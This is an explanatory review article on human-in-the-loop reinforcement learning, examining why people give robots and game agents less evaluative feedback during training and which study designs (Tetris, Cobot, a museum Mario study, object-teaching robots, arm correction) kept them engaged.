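# Why people give robots less feedback as a training session goes on, and what keeps them engaged

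## How do people train a robot with feedback, and how is their engagement measured?

A person can teach a robot a task without writing any code, by watching what it does and signalling approval or disapproval. The person is the teacher (many papers write "trainer"), and the robot, or a software agent on a screen, is the learner. Each signal is called evaluative feedback because it rates the learner's recent action, and it contains no instruction about what to do instead. Because the teacher only has to recognise good performance, someone who cannot program, and perhaps cannot do the task, can still teach the robot. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 robot studies published between 2020 and 2025, in which people gave feedback to robots for industrial work, assistance and care, and emergencies.

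A person training a robot may respond to nearly every action in the first few minutes but to very few later on. This is the weak point of training with feedback, because a robot that depends on those responses then has little new to learn from. Many of the experiments on this problem use a computer game instead of a robot, because a game is cheap to run and records everything.

### Two keys and a game of Tetris

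In Tetris, pieces of various shapes fall one at a time onto a board. A row disappears when it is full, and the game ends when the stack gets too high. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) had a software agent play while a person watched and could press one key for good play and another for bad. The nine people who trained agents this way knew that the aim was to clear rows, but the researchers told them nothing about how the agent learned.

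The agent makes one decision per piece: where to place it. Each decision is a time step, and this version of the game has fewer than one per second, which gives a person enough time to judge a placement before the next one. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, written π : S → A, where S is the set of possible situations (the state of the board and the piece to be placed) and A is the set of possible placements. Training the agent means changing its policy.

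In later Tetris experiments, teachers still used the two keys but could press more than once for emphasis. In *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012), repeated presses strengthened the signal, so feedback on a single placement could range from −4 to +4.

In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) applied the same learning method to a physical robot. MIT Media Lab's *Training a Robot using Positive and Negative Reinforcement* describes how the robot, Nexi, measured its distance and angle to a special marker and learned from a person's positive and negative signals whether to turn left, turn right, go forward or stay still.

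### How a key press changes behaviour

The method behind these experiments is TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Its central idea is that the learner should predict the teacher. Knox and Stone suppose that the teacher has some function H(s, a), the feedback he or she would give to action a in situation s. The learner builds an estimate of it, Ĥ(s, a), and acts on the estimate. For each Tetris piece the loop runs like this:

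1. The learner reads the state s of the game.
2. It computes Ĥ(s, a) for every possible placement a and makes the placement with the highest value. This is the greedy action.
3. The teacher presses a key, or does nothing, and the program adds up the presses into a number h.
4. If h is not zero, the program takes the error, h − Ĥ(s, a), and adjusts the model to make that error smaller. If h is zero, the model stays as it was.

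In Tetris the model is a weighted sum. The program describes each placement by 46 numbers, among them the changes in the height of each column and in the count of holes, and collects them in a vector f. The prediction is Ĥ(s, a) = w · f, where w is a list of weights, and the adjustment in step 4 is

w ← w + α (h − Ĥ(s, a)) f,

with α a small step size. Suppose the model predicts +0.5 for a placement that leaves a hole, and the teacher presses the "bad" key once. The error is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. The weight on holes moves down, and so does the prediction for every other placement that would leave a hole, including ones the teacher has never seen. One press therefore goes a long way, which helps to explain how the learners in the 2009 experiment averaged about 66 cleared lines per game by their third game.

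The same loop explains why TAMER doesn't need to try random actions. If the greedy action is poor, the teacher punishes it until its predicted feedback drops below that of another action, which the learner then tries. This works only while the teacher keeps pressing keys to give feedback.

TAMER also considers only the person's next response when it chooses an action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a programmed reward drives the learning, the learner has to work out which of many past actions led to a reward that may arrive much later. Knox and Stone argue that a human teacher has already done this work: a person who sees a Tetris piece block a column knows what trouble it will cause and presses "bad" at once. The program then only has to allow for the person's reaction time. This delay hardly matters in Tetris, but it matters a good deal in Mountain Car, another of their tasks,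 where a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill and takes a new action about every 150 milliseconds. There, the program spreads the credit for a press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, or about three time steps. A count of steps with a key press therefore means something different in each task. A Mountain Car teacher could press as often as is useful and still leave most steps without a press of their own.

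### A person in place of a reward function

A programmed reward function, such as "one point for each cleared line", returns a value after every time step and applies the same rule throughout training. Knox, Glass and colleagues point out that human feedback can vary in both frequency and quality. When people give feedback less often, the learner gets fewer examples, and when the feedback is worse, each example is less reliable.

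The amount and quality of feedback can both change during a single session. Most of the Tetris teachers in the 2009 experiment had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, and from then on most of the learners played with a fixed policy. Changes in quality are harder to see from outside. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, list fatigue and lapses of attention among the reasons feedback is unreliable, and argue that teachers' standards also shift during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods in which the reward signal changes during learning, separates human guidance from the other families it covers because the change comes from an outside trainer and not from the learning system alone.

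Some recent designs plan for a person to give feedback during only part of the training. In *GUIDE*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paid 50 adults $20 a session to give feedback for up to ten minutes. Training then continued with feedback from a model fitted to each person's earlier responses. People are unlikely to walk out of a short paid session, but they may still stop paying attention. Ji and Chen, who reused the data, describe some of the participants as disengaged. The experiment recorded feedback about twice a second as a continuous value between −1 and 1, so inattention would have to be detected from the values themselves rather than from a drop in the number of key presses.

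### What researchers count

Researchers who study people and robots don't agree on what "engagement" means. Oertel, Castellano and colleagues (2020), in *Engagement in Human-Agent Interaction*, reviewed 169 papers and found that some authors treat it as a state a person is either in or out of, while others treat it as a process of starting, maintaining and ending a connection. Some mean engagement with the robot as a social partner, and some mean engagement with the task. Many include an emotional component.

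*Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015) defines engagement as depth of participation, measured by how long a teacher trains and how much and how often they give feedback. These can all be read from a log file, but they capture only behaviour. A teacher who studies every placement and finds nothing to correct scores lower than one who keeps pressing the "good" key without paying attention.

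The most direct measure of engagement is the number of button presses. Li and colleagues counted presses separately from time steps with feedback, because three quick presses on one placement express a single judgement with emphasis. The feedback rate, also called feedback frequency, is the share of time steps that receive feedback. A teacher who responds to 48 out of 80 placements has a rate of 60%. To track changes during a session, researchers divide it into blocks. Knox, Glass and colleagues computed the feedback rate for every 80 time steps, and Li and colleagues counted presses for every 200.

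A learner that is meant to react to its teacher's behaviour needs a feedback rate that updates at every step, not just at the end of a block. Knox, Glass and colleagues calculated this rate from two sums. At each step the program multiplies both sums by 0.2, then adds 1 to the second, and adds 1 to the first only if the teacher gave feedback. The rate is the first sum divided by the second. Because the multiplier is so small, the rate mostly tracks the teacher's attention over the last step or two, so it is of little use for describing a session. If a teacher has responded to every step for a while, one miss lowers the rate from 1 to 0.2, and a second miss in a row lowers it to 0.04.

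Researchers measure training time in minutes or in time steps, and the two measures can give different results. In Li and colleagues' study, teachers could set how fast the pieces fell, so those who chose a faster speed got through more steps in the same ten minutes. The program also started a training session at the first key press and ended it when no feedback came, so training time was partly a measure of key pressing.

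Robot studies use most of these measures less often than one might expect. Of the 20 studies in the review by Coroiu and colleagues, eight reported the total number of feedback data points, which was the most commonly reported aspect of human feedback. Two looked at whether the feedback was correct and one at its timing. A session total helps in judging how much data a method needs, but it is the same whether people gave feedback evenly throughout the session or all in the first five minutes.

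### Leaving and fading

A teacher can also stop giving feedback altogether. Researchers studying online health programmes met this problem early, because nearly everybody stops using them. In *The Law of Attrition*, Eysenbach (2005) cites a self-help programme for panic disorder that 12 of 1,161 people completed. He separates people who stop answering a study's questionnaires from people who stay in the study but stop using the programme. He recommends plotting a curve for each group and reporting a "usage half-life", the time by which half the users have stopped.

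For robot training, a slightly different distinction is useful, between teachers who drop out and teachers who stay at the keyboard but give less feedback. A teacher drops out by ending the session or not coming back, whether or not they later fill in a questionnaire. The two behaviors affect the learner differently, and a graph of total feedback may not show which one happened.

Take an invented case. Ten teachers each train their own learner. In the first block of 100 time steps, every one of them gives feedback on 60 steps and presses the key twice each time. That makes 10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 presses. In a later block the total is 600. At least three different things could have happened:

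| | Teachers still training | Steps with feedback, per teacher | Presses per such step | Total presses | Feedback rate of those present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 10 | 60 | 2 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Later: half have left | 5 | 60 | 2 | 600 | 60% |
| Later: everyone responds half as often | 10 | 30 | 2 | 600 | 30% |
| Later: nobody repeats a press | 10 | 60 | 1 | 600 | 60% |

Suppose ten people each train a robot, and the total feedback falls by half. If five people have quit, their robots stop improving while the other five are unaffected. An interface that persuades people to stay would help in this case, but one that nags the remaining trainers would target the wrong people. If all ten people instead respond half as often, every robot keeps learning, but from half as many examples.

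Each learner still gets 60 judgements per block, but under TAMER's update rule the loss of emphasis affects what it learns. Suppose a learner has come to predict +2 for a good placement because its teacher used to press twice. If the teacher still approves but now presses once, the error is 1 − 2 = −1, and the program lowers its estimate of a placement that the teacher has just praised. If all the teacher's responses shrink in proportion, the ranking of placements can survive, and a greedy learner uses only the ranking. While the estimates adjust, however, the model mixes old strong signals with new weak ones.

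The feedback rate distinguishes these cases only if the researcher states whose steps are in the denominator. In the second row, the rate is 60% among the five teachers who remain. If the researcher counts the five who left as giving no feedback, the average over all ten is 30%, the same as if everyone had stayed but given less feedback.

Published studies handle people who stop early in different ways. Knox, Glass and colleagues analysed a fixed number of time steps and left out anyone who trained for less. In one of their two experiments, they removed six people for stopping before 800 steps and nine more for giving hardly any feedback. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four of their 48 participants for giving no feedback. Curves from such data cover only people who stayed and took part, so they probably overstate how engaged teachers are in general. Li and colleagues let people train over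 the internet as often as they liked for seven days, which is closer to how somebody might train a robot at home. Every teacher in their control group, which used a plain interface, had stopped by about time step 2,800. In a group like that, the number of presses per block falls both when people leave and when those who remain give less feedback.

Averaging over only the people still present can also mislead, because those who leave early may differ from those who stay. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, gives an example from Facebook. Across all users, the time spent on each item seemed to rise during a session, but among sessions of equal length it fell. People who looked at items quickly also tended to have short sessions, so the later minutes contained mostly slow readers. The same could happen with the ten teachers. Suppose five respond to 80% of steps and five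 to 40%, for an average of 60%. If the less active five leave and the others drop to 70%, the average among those present rises to 70%, although every remaining teacher is giving less feedback. Lerman avoids this problem by comparing only sessions of the same length. That is easy with millions of Facebook sessions but hard with the 16 to 19 teachers in each of Li and colleagues' groups, where each curve may be based on only two or three people.

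## How much does feedback fall over a session, and does it always fall?

When people can choose how often to give feedback, they usually give less as time goes on. The drop is hard to summarize in one figure because researchers have counted different things over periods ranging from 15 minutes to five months. But in two robot studies from the 2020s, people kept up their teaching or became more thorough.

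### Five months in a chat room

The earliest long record dates from 2000, when a software agent called Cobot began learning from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues first reported the experiment in 2001 and described it in full in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (2006). Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public chat room that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as bringing up sport or politics, introducing two users to each other, or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and it also counted common gestures, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker signals. It learned each user's preferences separately, then acted on a mixture of those of whoever was in the room.

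Over five months Cobot took 63,123 actions, and users rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, or 5%. A few people gave much of this feedback. Of the 254 users who gave any, 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 responded to 50 or more. One person, called User M in the study, responded to 594.

Users gave Cobot less feedback as the months passed. Isbell and colleagues added up all the rewards and punishments, ignoring the sign, and divided by the number of actions so far. This running average fell for the users as a whole, and also for two keen teachers, User M and User S. The researchers offer two explanations. One is that tastes change, and LambdaMOO users often became irritated by features they had enjoyed when new. The other is that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot for doing what they wanted.

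The researchers support the second explanation by noting that Cobot had learned what M and S liked, and that both still responded less often. User M liked "roll calls", a word game in which someone announces a complaint and everyone who shares it joins in, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose a roll call 99% of the time. But five months of roll calls could bore even someone who likes them, so the drop in M's feedback fits either explanation.

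A running average also keeps falling after the real rate has levelled off. Suppose, with invented figures, that users respond to 10% of the first 10,000 actions and 4% of later actions. The running average is 10% at action 10,000, 7% at action 20,000 and 5% at action 60,000, even though the real rate stays at 4% after the first 10,000 actions. Cobot's curve therefore shows that people gave less feedback later than earlier, but it can't show when the fall happened or whether it ever stopped.

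The curve for all users also doesn't separate people who left from people who stayed and responded less. The curves for M and S avoid part of this problem, since each follows one person. But someone who visited the Living Room less often would probably also have responded to fewer of Cobot's actions, even if they were just as attentive while there. The record covers months of separate visits, so it provides little evidence about what happens within one sitting.

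### Fifteen minutes in a museum

Feedback fell much faster in experiments with TAMER. In a 51-person Tetris study, for example, everyone in the control group had stopped giving feedback by about step 2,800. The largest measurement of this kind comes from NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam, where 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a learner to play a video game. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports the first results and lists 352 children among the teachers. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment in most detail.

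The game was Infinite Mario, a version of Super Mario Bros in which the character runs to the right, avoids monsters and collects coins. Finishing a level earned 100 points, and collecting a coin or killing a monster earned one. The penalty was ten points for dying and a hundredth of a point for each time step. Visitors came in groups of up to four, usually relatives or friends. They sat in the same room at separate tables, facing away from each other, and each trained their own learner with the same two keys as in Tetris. A session lasted 15 minutes, but anyone could leave sooner.

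The researchers already knew that teachers press fewer keys as training goes on, and they wanted to find out whether a learner could use the teacher's facial expressions instead. They filmed all the teachers and told some of them that happy and sad expressions would help to train the learner, although only the keys did. They also showed some teachers a leaderboard with the first names, latest scores and ranks of the others in their group. All the teachers, including those in the control group, saw a bar chart of their own learner's scores.

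The researchers excluded 63 people, most of them because they had misunderstood the instructions, pressed keys at random or interrupted their relatives. That left 498:

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 135 |
| Told that faces count too | 100 | 154 |

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, plotted the average number of time steps with feedback per 200 steps, up to step 2,800. In all four groups, this number rose at first and then fell steeply. The plot's scale ends at 60, so even at the peak the average teacher responded to less than a third of the steps. Nobody had a practice round, because the researchers worried that people would tire of making faces, so the early rise may have come from teachers spending the first minutes getting used to the keys and the game. Because of this rise, a fall measured from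 the first 200 steps is smaller than one measured from the peak.

This graph also mixes teachers leaving with teachers giving less feedback, because it gives an average for each block without showing how many people were still training. Teachers could also press the space bar to freeze the learner's policy and watch it play, and the feedback keys did nothing until they switched training back on. If those steps counted towards the blocks, a teacher who was happy with Mario's play and just watching would look the same on the graph as a bored one.

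Some teachers, however, hadn't finished teaching. The researchers saved each learner's policy every 200 steps and tested it on 20 games. Scores climbed quickly, then dropped partway through the session. Based on what they observed in the room, the researchers thought the scores dropped because teachers had changed their goal. Once Mario could run to the end of a level, teachers tried to teach something harder, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned no points. To do that, they had to discourage the constant running to the right that had produced the good scores.

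Li and colleagues' results on facial expressions are promising, but they cover only moments when the teacher was already giving feedback. The researchers trained a neural network on two-second video clips, each centred on a key press, to predict from the teacher's face whether the press was positive or negative. The network was right 66% of the time in the control group and 78% of the time among people who had both the leaderboard and the instruction about faces, compared with about 50% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced that last group's key presses with the network's predictions, the learners scored around 10 points, compared with around 20 when they learned from the actual presses. To make up for missing feedback, a network would have to read faces during the long stretches without key presses, when the teacher may be reacting to something other than the robot.

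### Did the leaderboard help?

The three reports on the museum data disagree about whether competing on a leaderboard makes visitors press more feedback keys, but any increase is small. In 2015, Li and colleagues found slightly more total feedback with the leaderboard than without it (p = 0.05, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the leaderboard made no difference). The effect size was r = 0.10, so the leaderboard accounted for about 1% of the variation between people. The difference was even smaller among teachers who had heard that faces count (p = 0.15). Li and colleagues' 2016 report described more feedback with the leaderboard before step 1,000, but their 2020 article tested this early difference and found that it was not significant.

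In the 2015 comparison of final scores, learners whose teachers saw the leaderboard did not score significantly higher (p = 0.30 with keys only, p = 0.21 with the instruction about faces). A different analysis in 2016 did find a significant learning benefit (p = 0.035), which was largest among the best teachers (p = 0.01). The 2020 article repeats that conclusion.

The later analysis takes into account how far each learner usually got in the game, because finishing a level is worth 100 points, which splits the scores into three clumps and makes a plain comparison of averages noisy. But the level a learner reaches is itself a result of the training. If the leaderboard lifts some weak learners from the first clump into the second, and they become its weakest members, they pull its average down even though they have all improved. Comparisons within clumps can therefore hide a real benefit or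 suggest a false one, so p = 0.035 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the benefit is real, it probably came from better or better-timed feedback, since the amount of feedback hardly changed.

The museum was also a hard place to test the effect of competition. Teachers without a leaderboard could see their own learner's score, and their relatives were in the same room, so some of them were probably competing anyway.

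### Coming back for another session

Museum visitors train a robot only once, but for a household robot it matters more whether people keep teaching it over repeated sessions. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) had 40 students at the University of Waterloo teach a robot with a camera and an arm to recognise household objects. Each student came for five sessions of 20 to 30 minutes and taught five new objects each time. The student put an object on the table, typed its name into a tablet and saved as many pictures as they liked. They then asked the robot to point to objects, and could teach it again if it got one wrong.

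Ayub and colleagues found no significant change from the first session to the fifth in the effort students put into teaching a robot. They measured pictures per object (p = 0.056), the number of times students started a round of teaching (p = 0.78) and repeat lessons after a mistake (p = 0.41). The 40 students completed all 200 sessions, so dropout can't have distorted the result. The students gave the robot correct labels instead of pressing "good" or "bad", but labelling also takes effort that people can cut back on.

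The first of those p-values is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it hides a difference between two groups of students. Half the students had a robot that forgot earlier objects whenever it learned new ones. Its accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to between 22% and 29% in the others. Among the students with this robot, those who had programmed robots before were saving about 11 pictures per object by the last session, while the rest saved about three. The experienced students apparently tried to make up for the robot's failures with more data, but experience made no significant difference to how well the robots performed.

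Several features of the study made a decline less likely. Every session brought new objects, and each needed at least one picture, so the amount of teaching could not fall to zero. Sessions were a few days apart and students were paid 6 Canadian dollars for each, according to *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a companion paper on the students' opinions of the robot. Voluntary teaching was rare throughout, so it had little room to fall. Students retaught an object from the current session in only 46 of the 200 sessions, and only six students ever went back to objects from an earlier one. The number of pictures also varied so much between students that the study could have missed a moderate decline.

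In 2024, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues published a larger version of the study, *A Human-Centered View of Continual Learning*. They added 20 people whose robot retrained on all the earlier objects each time, for a total of 300 sessions. Based on earlier work on long-term contact with robots, they expected users' excitement to fade as the novelty wore off. But people may keep putting effort into teaching a robot long after it has stopped being fun.

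Neither study tracked how teaching changed from minute to minute within a session. People's effort could fall towards the end of each session and recover before the next, and the session averages would still look flat.

### Correcting a robot that never improves

The clearest case of feedback holding up comes from an experiment in which people steered a robot arm by hand. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch an arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and to push it towards the right hole whenever they saw fit. Each person supervised 64 attempts. They believed the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more for each success. In fact, the arm followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full payment. Without help, the plan would have succeeded 75% of the time for half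 the participants and 25% of the time for the other half.

Participants were more likely to miss a failure in the first half of the session than in the second (p = 0.0095). Overall, they missed 11% of the poor robot's failures and 3% of the good one's. The arm was due to fail in 1,920 of the 3,840 attempts, and participants made just over 1,950 corrections, some of them unnecessary.

Short sessions can't explain this result, because Wang and colleagues recruited only people who could stand for up to an hour. Money may explain part of it, since participants thought they would lose some for every failure they missed. The measure matters too. Wang and colleagues calculated the share of failures that people corrected, while the museum study counted all the time steps on which they responded. If a teacher corrects every mistake, the first measure stays at 100% throughout a session, but the second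 falls whenever the learner makes fewer mistakes. Here the arm never improved, so there was as much to correct at the end as at the beginning.

### Comparing the curves

| Experiment | Time covered | Measure | Change | Does it separate leaving from fading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobot | 5 months of casual visits | Rewards and punishments per action, as a running average | Fell | No |
| Infinite Mario | One session of up to 15 minutes | Steps with feedback per 200 steps | Rose, then fell steeply | No |
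| Teaching objects | Five sessions, days apart | Pictures, rounds of teaching and repeat lessons per session | No significant change | Yes, everyone finished |
| Correcting an arm | One session of 64 attempts | Share of failures corrected | Rose | Yes, everyone finished |

The steep fall within a session took only minutes, so a short session doesn't protect against it. Unlike the others, the two studies without a decline each gave people a definite job. A student with five unfamiliar objects on the table, or a supervisor watching an arm head for the wrong hole, can see what the robot needs next. A Mario teacher has to decide several times a minute whether another jump deserves a comment. The two studies without a decline also paid their participants, who stayed to the end, whereas LambdaMOO users and museum visitors could leave whenever they liked. The studies differ in so many ways that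 we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the job and how much from the pay.

Some designs rule out a falling feedback rate. With a continuous scale like the one in GUIDE, the computer keeps recording values even when the teacher isn't paying attention, so the rate stays flat because of the equipment.

The evidence for a decline also comes from a small group of connected researchers. Peter Stone worked on both Cobot and TAMER, and Bradley Knox, who developed TAMER with Stone, later worked with Li on Tetris. The museum study reproduced the Tetris pattern in a new game with about ten times as many people, which makes a fluke unlikely. But it used the same learning method and the same two keys, and each person had only one session, so it can't show whether a teacher who has almost stopped responding after 15 minutes would start again at full rate the next day.

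## Do people give less feedback because the learner has improved?

A teacher may give less feedback because the learner needs less. Once a robot stops making mistakes, its teacher has nothing to correct, and someone who has praised the same good move twenty times may see no point in praising it again. If so, a falling feedback rate means the training has worked, and an interface that pushes people to keep responding wastes their time. Cobot's developers thought this might explain why LambdaMOO users rewarded it less and less.

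A drop in mistakes can't by itself explain why people give less feedback. In both of Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiments, teachers gave more praise than punishment. Suppose a teacher responds to every placement. As the learner improves, the teacher presses the "good" key more often and the "bad" key less often, but the feedback rate stays at 100%. The rate can fall only if teachers stop praising good moves. So it matters whether people judge a move by how good it is or by how it compares with the learner's usual play.

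### The same step, praised or punished

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. They told each worker that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task from earlier training, and showed examples. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares. The alright dog avoided them but took a detour that began with a step to the left. The good dog took the shortest route that avoided green.

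Each person watched three walks. In the first two, the dog behaved as the researchers had described. In the third, every dog took the detour. All the participants therefore saw the same first step from the same square, and only the dog's history differed. After every step they set a slider that ran from −50 to 50, with scolding and a mild electric shock on the negative side, praise and treats on the positive side, and "do nothing" at 0. These were their responses to the first step of the third walk:

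| Behaviour in the first two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the detour if the dog had been trampling the green squares, and to punish it otherwise. Feedback that depends on how the learner has been behaving is called policy-dependent. It conflicts with TAMER's assumption that a teacher has one fixed function H(s, a), because some people praised and others punished the same action in the same situation, depending on what the dog had done before.

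The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger than the evidence for the praise itself. The "bad" group differed from each of the others at p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons. But its mean of 9.8 was significantly above zero only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction (p < 0.05). A two-sided test would have given p of about 0.09. The "alright" and "good" groups did not differ significantly from each other.

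The experiment also did not measure how often people choose to give feedback, because participants had to set the slider after every step. The three short walks left little time for feedback to decline. MacGlashan and colleagues noted that trainers in earlier studies had tapered their feedback, and named policy-dependent feedback and fatigue as possible explanations.

Some later papers make a stronger claim. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 paper that builds on the same work, describes trainers as increasingly unlikely to praise good behaviour once it is routine, and presents this as a finding of the user studies. In 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still cited the 2017 study for the weaker claim that trainers reward improvement on the learner's current ability. The dog experiment supports the weaker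 claim, but it does not show whether people stop responding to a learner that has become good.

### Why praise might shrink

MacGlashan and colleagues connect the two with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage. It compares one action with the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward expected if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the total expected if the learner also uses that policy to choose its action in s, so it is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner chooses each action. If people give feedback in proportion to the advantage, they will praise a good action only while it is better than what the learner normally does.

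Suppose a learner has two possible actions, a good one worth 10 and a bad one worth 0, and picks the good one with probability p. The expected value is then V = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p. The advantage of the good action is 10 − 10p, and the advantage of the bad one is −10p.

| How often the learner chooses the good action | V | Advantage of the good action | Advantage of the bad action | Average size of feedback per step |
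|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 | −5 | 5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 | −9.9 | 0.2 |

The good action is worth 10 in every row, but the praise for it falls from 5 to 0.1 because it has become normal. A mistake draws harsher punishment from 9.9 than from 5, but mistakes become so rare that the average amount of feedback still shrinks. (The last column ignores the sign, so a punishment of 9 counts as 9.)

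These numbers describe the size of feedback, but a teacher with two keys can't vary the size of a key press, so we need another assumption to predict how often they give feedback. Suppose the teacher responds only when the advantage is at least 2 in either direction. When the learner is right half the time, the teacher responds to every step. When it is right 90% of the time, a good move has an advantage of only 1, so the teacher responds only to mistakes, which are 10% of steps. At 99%, the feedback rate is 1%. The advantage changes smoothly as the learner improves, but the feedback rate drops suddenly when the advantage of a good move falls below 2, which would look a lot like the teacher losing interest.

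Real teachers don't follow the formula closely. In the dog experiment, suppose the walk through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. The advantage of the detour is then 6 for someone with a bad dog, 0 with an alright dog and −4 with a good dog. The formula roughly matches the feedback people gave the bad and good dogs. But it predicts that people with an alright dog would be neutral about a step the dog had already taken on both earlier walks, and they punished that step at least as harshly as anyone else did. Teachers may have been comparing the dog's route with the shortest route, and making allowances only if the dog had been doing worse before. Or the people with an alright dog may have been annoyed that it was taking the same detour for the third time.

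The formula also doesn't fit the balance of praise and punishment in Tetris. In each row of the table, praise and punishment cancel out on average. For example, when 90% of moves are good, nine good moves get 1 point of praise each and one bad move gets 9 points of punishment. Knox and colleagues found more praise than punishment in every group. Teachers whose expectations lag behind the learner's progress would be pleasantly surprised more often than not, which could explain some of the extra praise. But it is just as likely that people praise good moves partly because they are good.

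### A dog that learns the route

In a related set of experiments, praise declined over time. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 37 people train one virtual dog to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Training lasted eight "game days" of up to six steps each. The researchers had scripted the dog to improve over the first five days, whatever feedback it received, and to perform perfectly on days six and seven. Feedback for correct steps became less positive from day three onwards but remained positive. Ho and colleagues suggested that some teachers were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

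Two perfect days might have been too few for the praise to disappear. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues gave 41 people a dog that was perfect for seven straight days. On a scale from −1 to 1, praise for correct steps on the way to the house fell by about 0.05 a day. On day 12 it was still about 0.43, close to the slider's point for verbal praise. The advantage of a correct step is zero for a dog that always takes it, so praise fell as the formula predicts but stayed far above the value it gives.

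The dog's improvement may not have caused even this decline, because the dog became more skilled as the teachers spent more time on the task, and there was no comparison group whose dog kept performing badly. The slider also started at "doing nothing" on every step, so a teacher who was tired of dragging it would have given smaller rewards too. The dog got worse again on day 13. If praise for its remaining correct steps had jumped then, that would have been evidence against tiredness, but the published analysis of the rewards stops at day 12.

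The same article offers a reason people might give less feedback as the learner improves. It distinguishes using a reward as an incentive, like a biscuit that a dog will work for, from using it as a message that the last step was right. To find out which way people use rewards, the researchers looked for feedback that a biscuit-seeking dog could exploit. If the owner rewards every step towards the house and doesn't punish the steps back enough, the dog can earn more by walking in circles than by going inside. In an experiment where people rated isolated steps by different dogs, 36 out of 39 gave feedback with this kind of loophole, which makes sense if they meant their rewards as messages.

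An incentive has to continue for as long as the owner wants the behaviour, but a message can stop once the learner has understood it. The theory would explain why a teacher might stop giving feedback once the dog performs perfectly. However, the model in these papers treats each reward as a comment on a single action and does not account for what the learner already knows. In 2015, Ho and colleagues acknowledged that the model did not fully explain the shrinking rewards, and proposed adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner had learned so far.

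### Teachers who thought they were critics

Knox and colleagues had tested a simpler version of the idea in 2012. Most of them suspected that teachers "satisfice", or settle for a result that is good enough. A teacher would give feedback until the learner played reasonably well, then cut back sharply, and the learner would never get the feedback it needed to become excellent. If people cut back because they feel their teaching is done, then people who don't know they are teaching should keep giving feedback.

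The researchers therefore told 27 students that the Tetris player was learning from their feedback, and told another 30 that they were critiquing a recording of a learner. In fact, the learners in both groups learned from the key presses. They compared feedback rates over nine blocks of 80 time steps, and used 20 games to test what each learner had learned by the end of each block.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the feedback rate, overall or in how it changed from block to block (p > 0.60). The learners also played about equally well. A large p-value can mean that a study had too few people, so the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on feedback rates were 4.67 times as likely if the groups were the same as if they differed by an amount drawn from a standard range of possible effects.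 The factor for the learners' performance was 4.28. Researchers commonly treat anything above 3 as substantial evidence. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would end up about 82% confident that the role makes no difference to the feedback rate.

This is fairly good evidence that knowing you are a teacher does not, on balance, make you stop early. It is much weaker evidence about whether improvement reduces feedback, because both groups watched learners that were getting better. A critic who has already approved of ten tidy placements may find the eleventh as unremarkable as a teacher would. If improvement reduces feedback in both roles, feedback will decline in the same way in both groups. Testing for that would have required a group whose learner did not improve.

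Two opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Some of the researchers had predicted that people who knew they were teaching would be more engaged and give more feedback. If knowing this also made them stop sooner, the groups' averages could still have been similar. The block-by-block comparison makes this less likely, since the extra feedback should show up early and the stopping late. But with about 30 people per group, the study could have missed a modest shift from more feedback to less.

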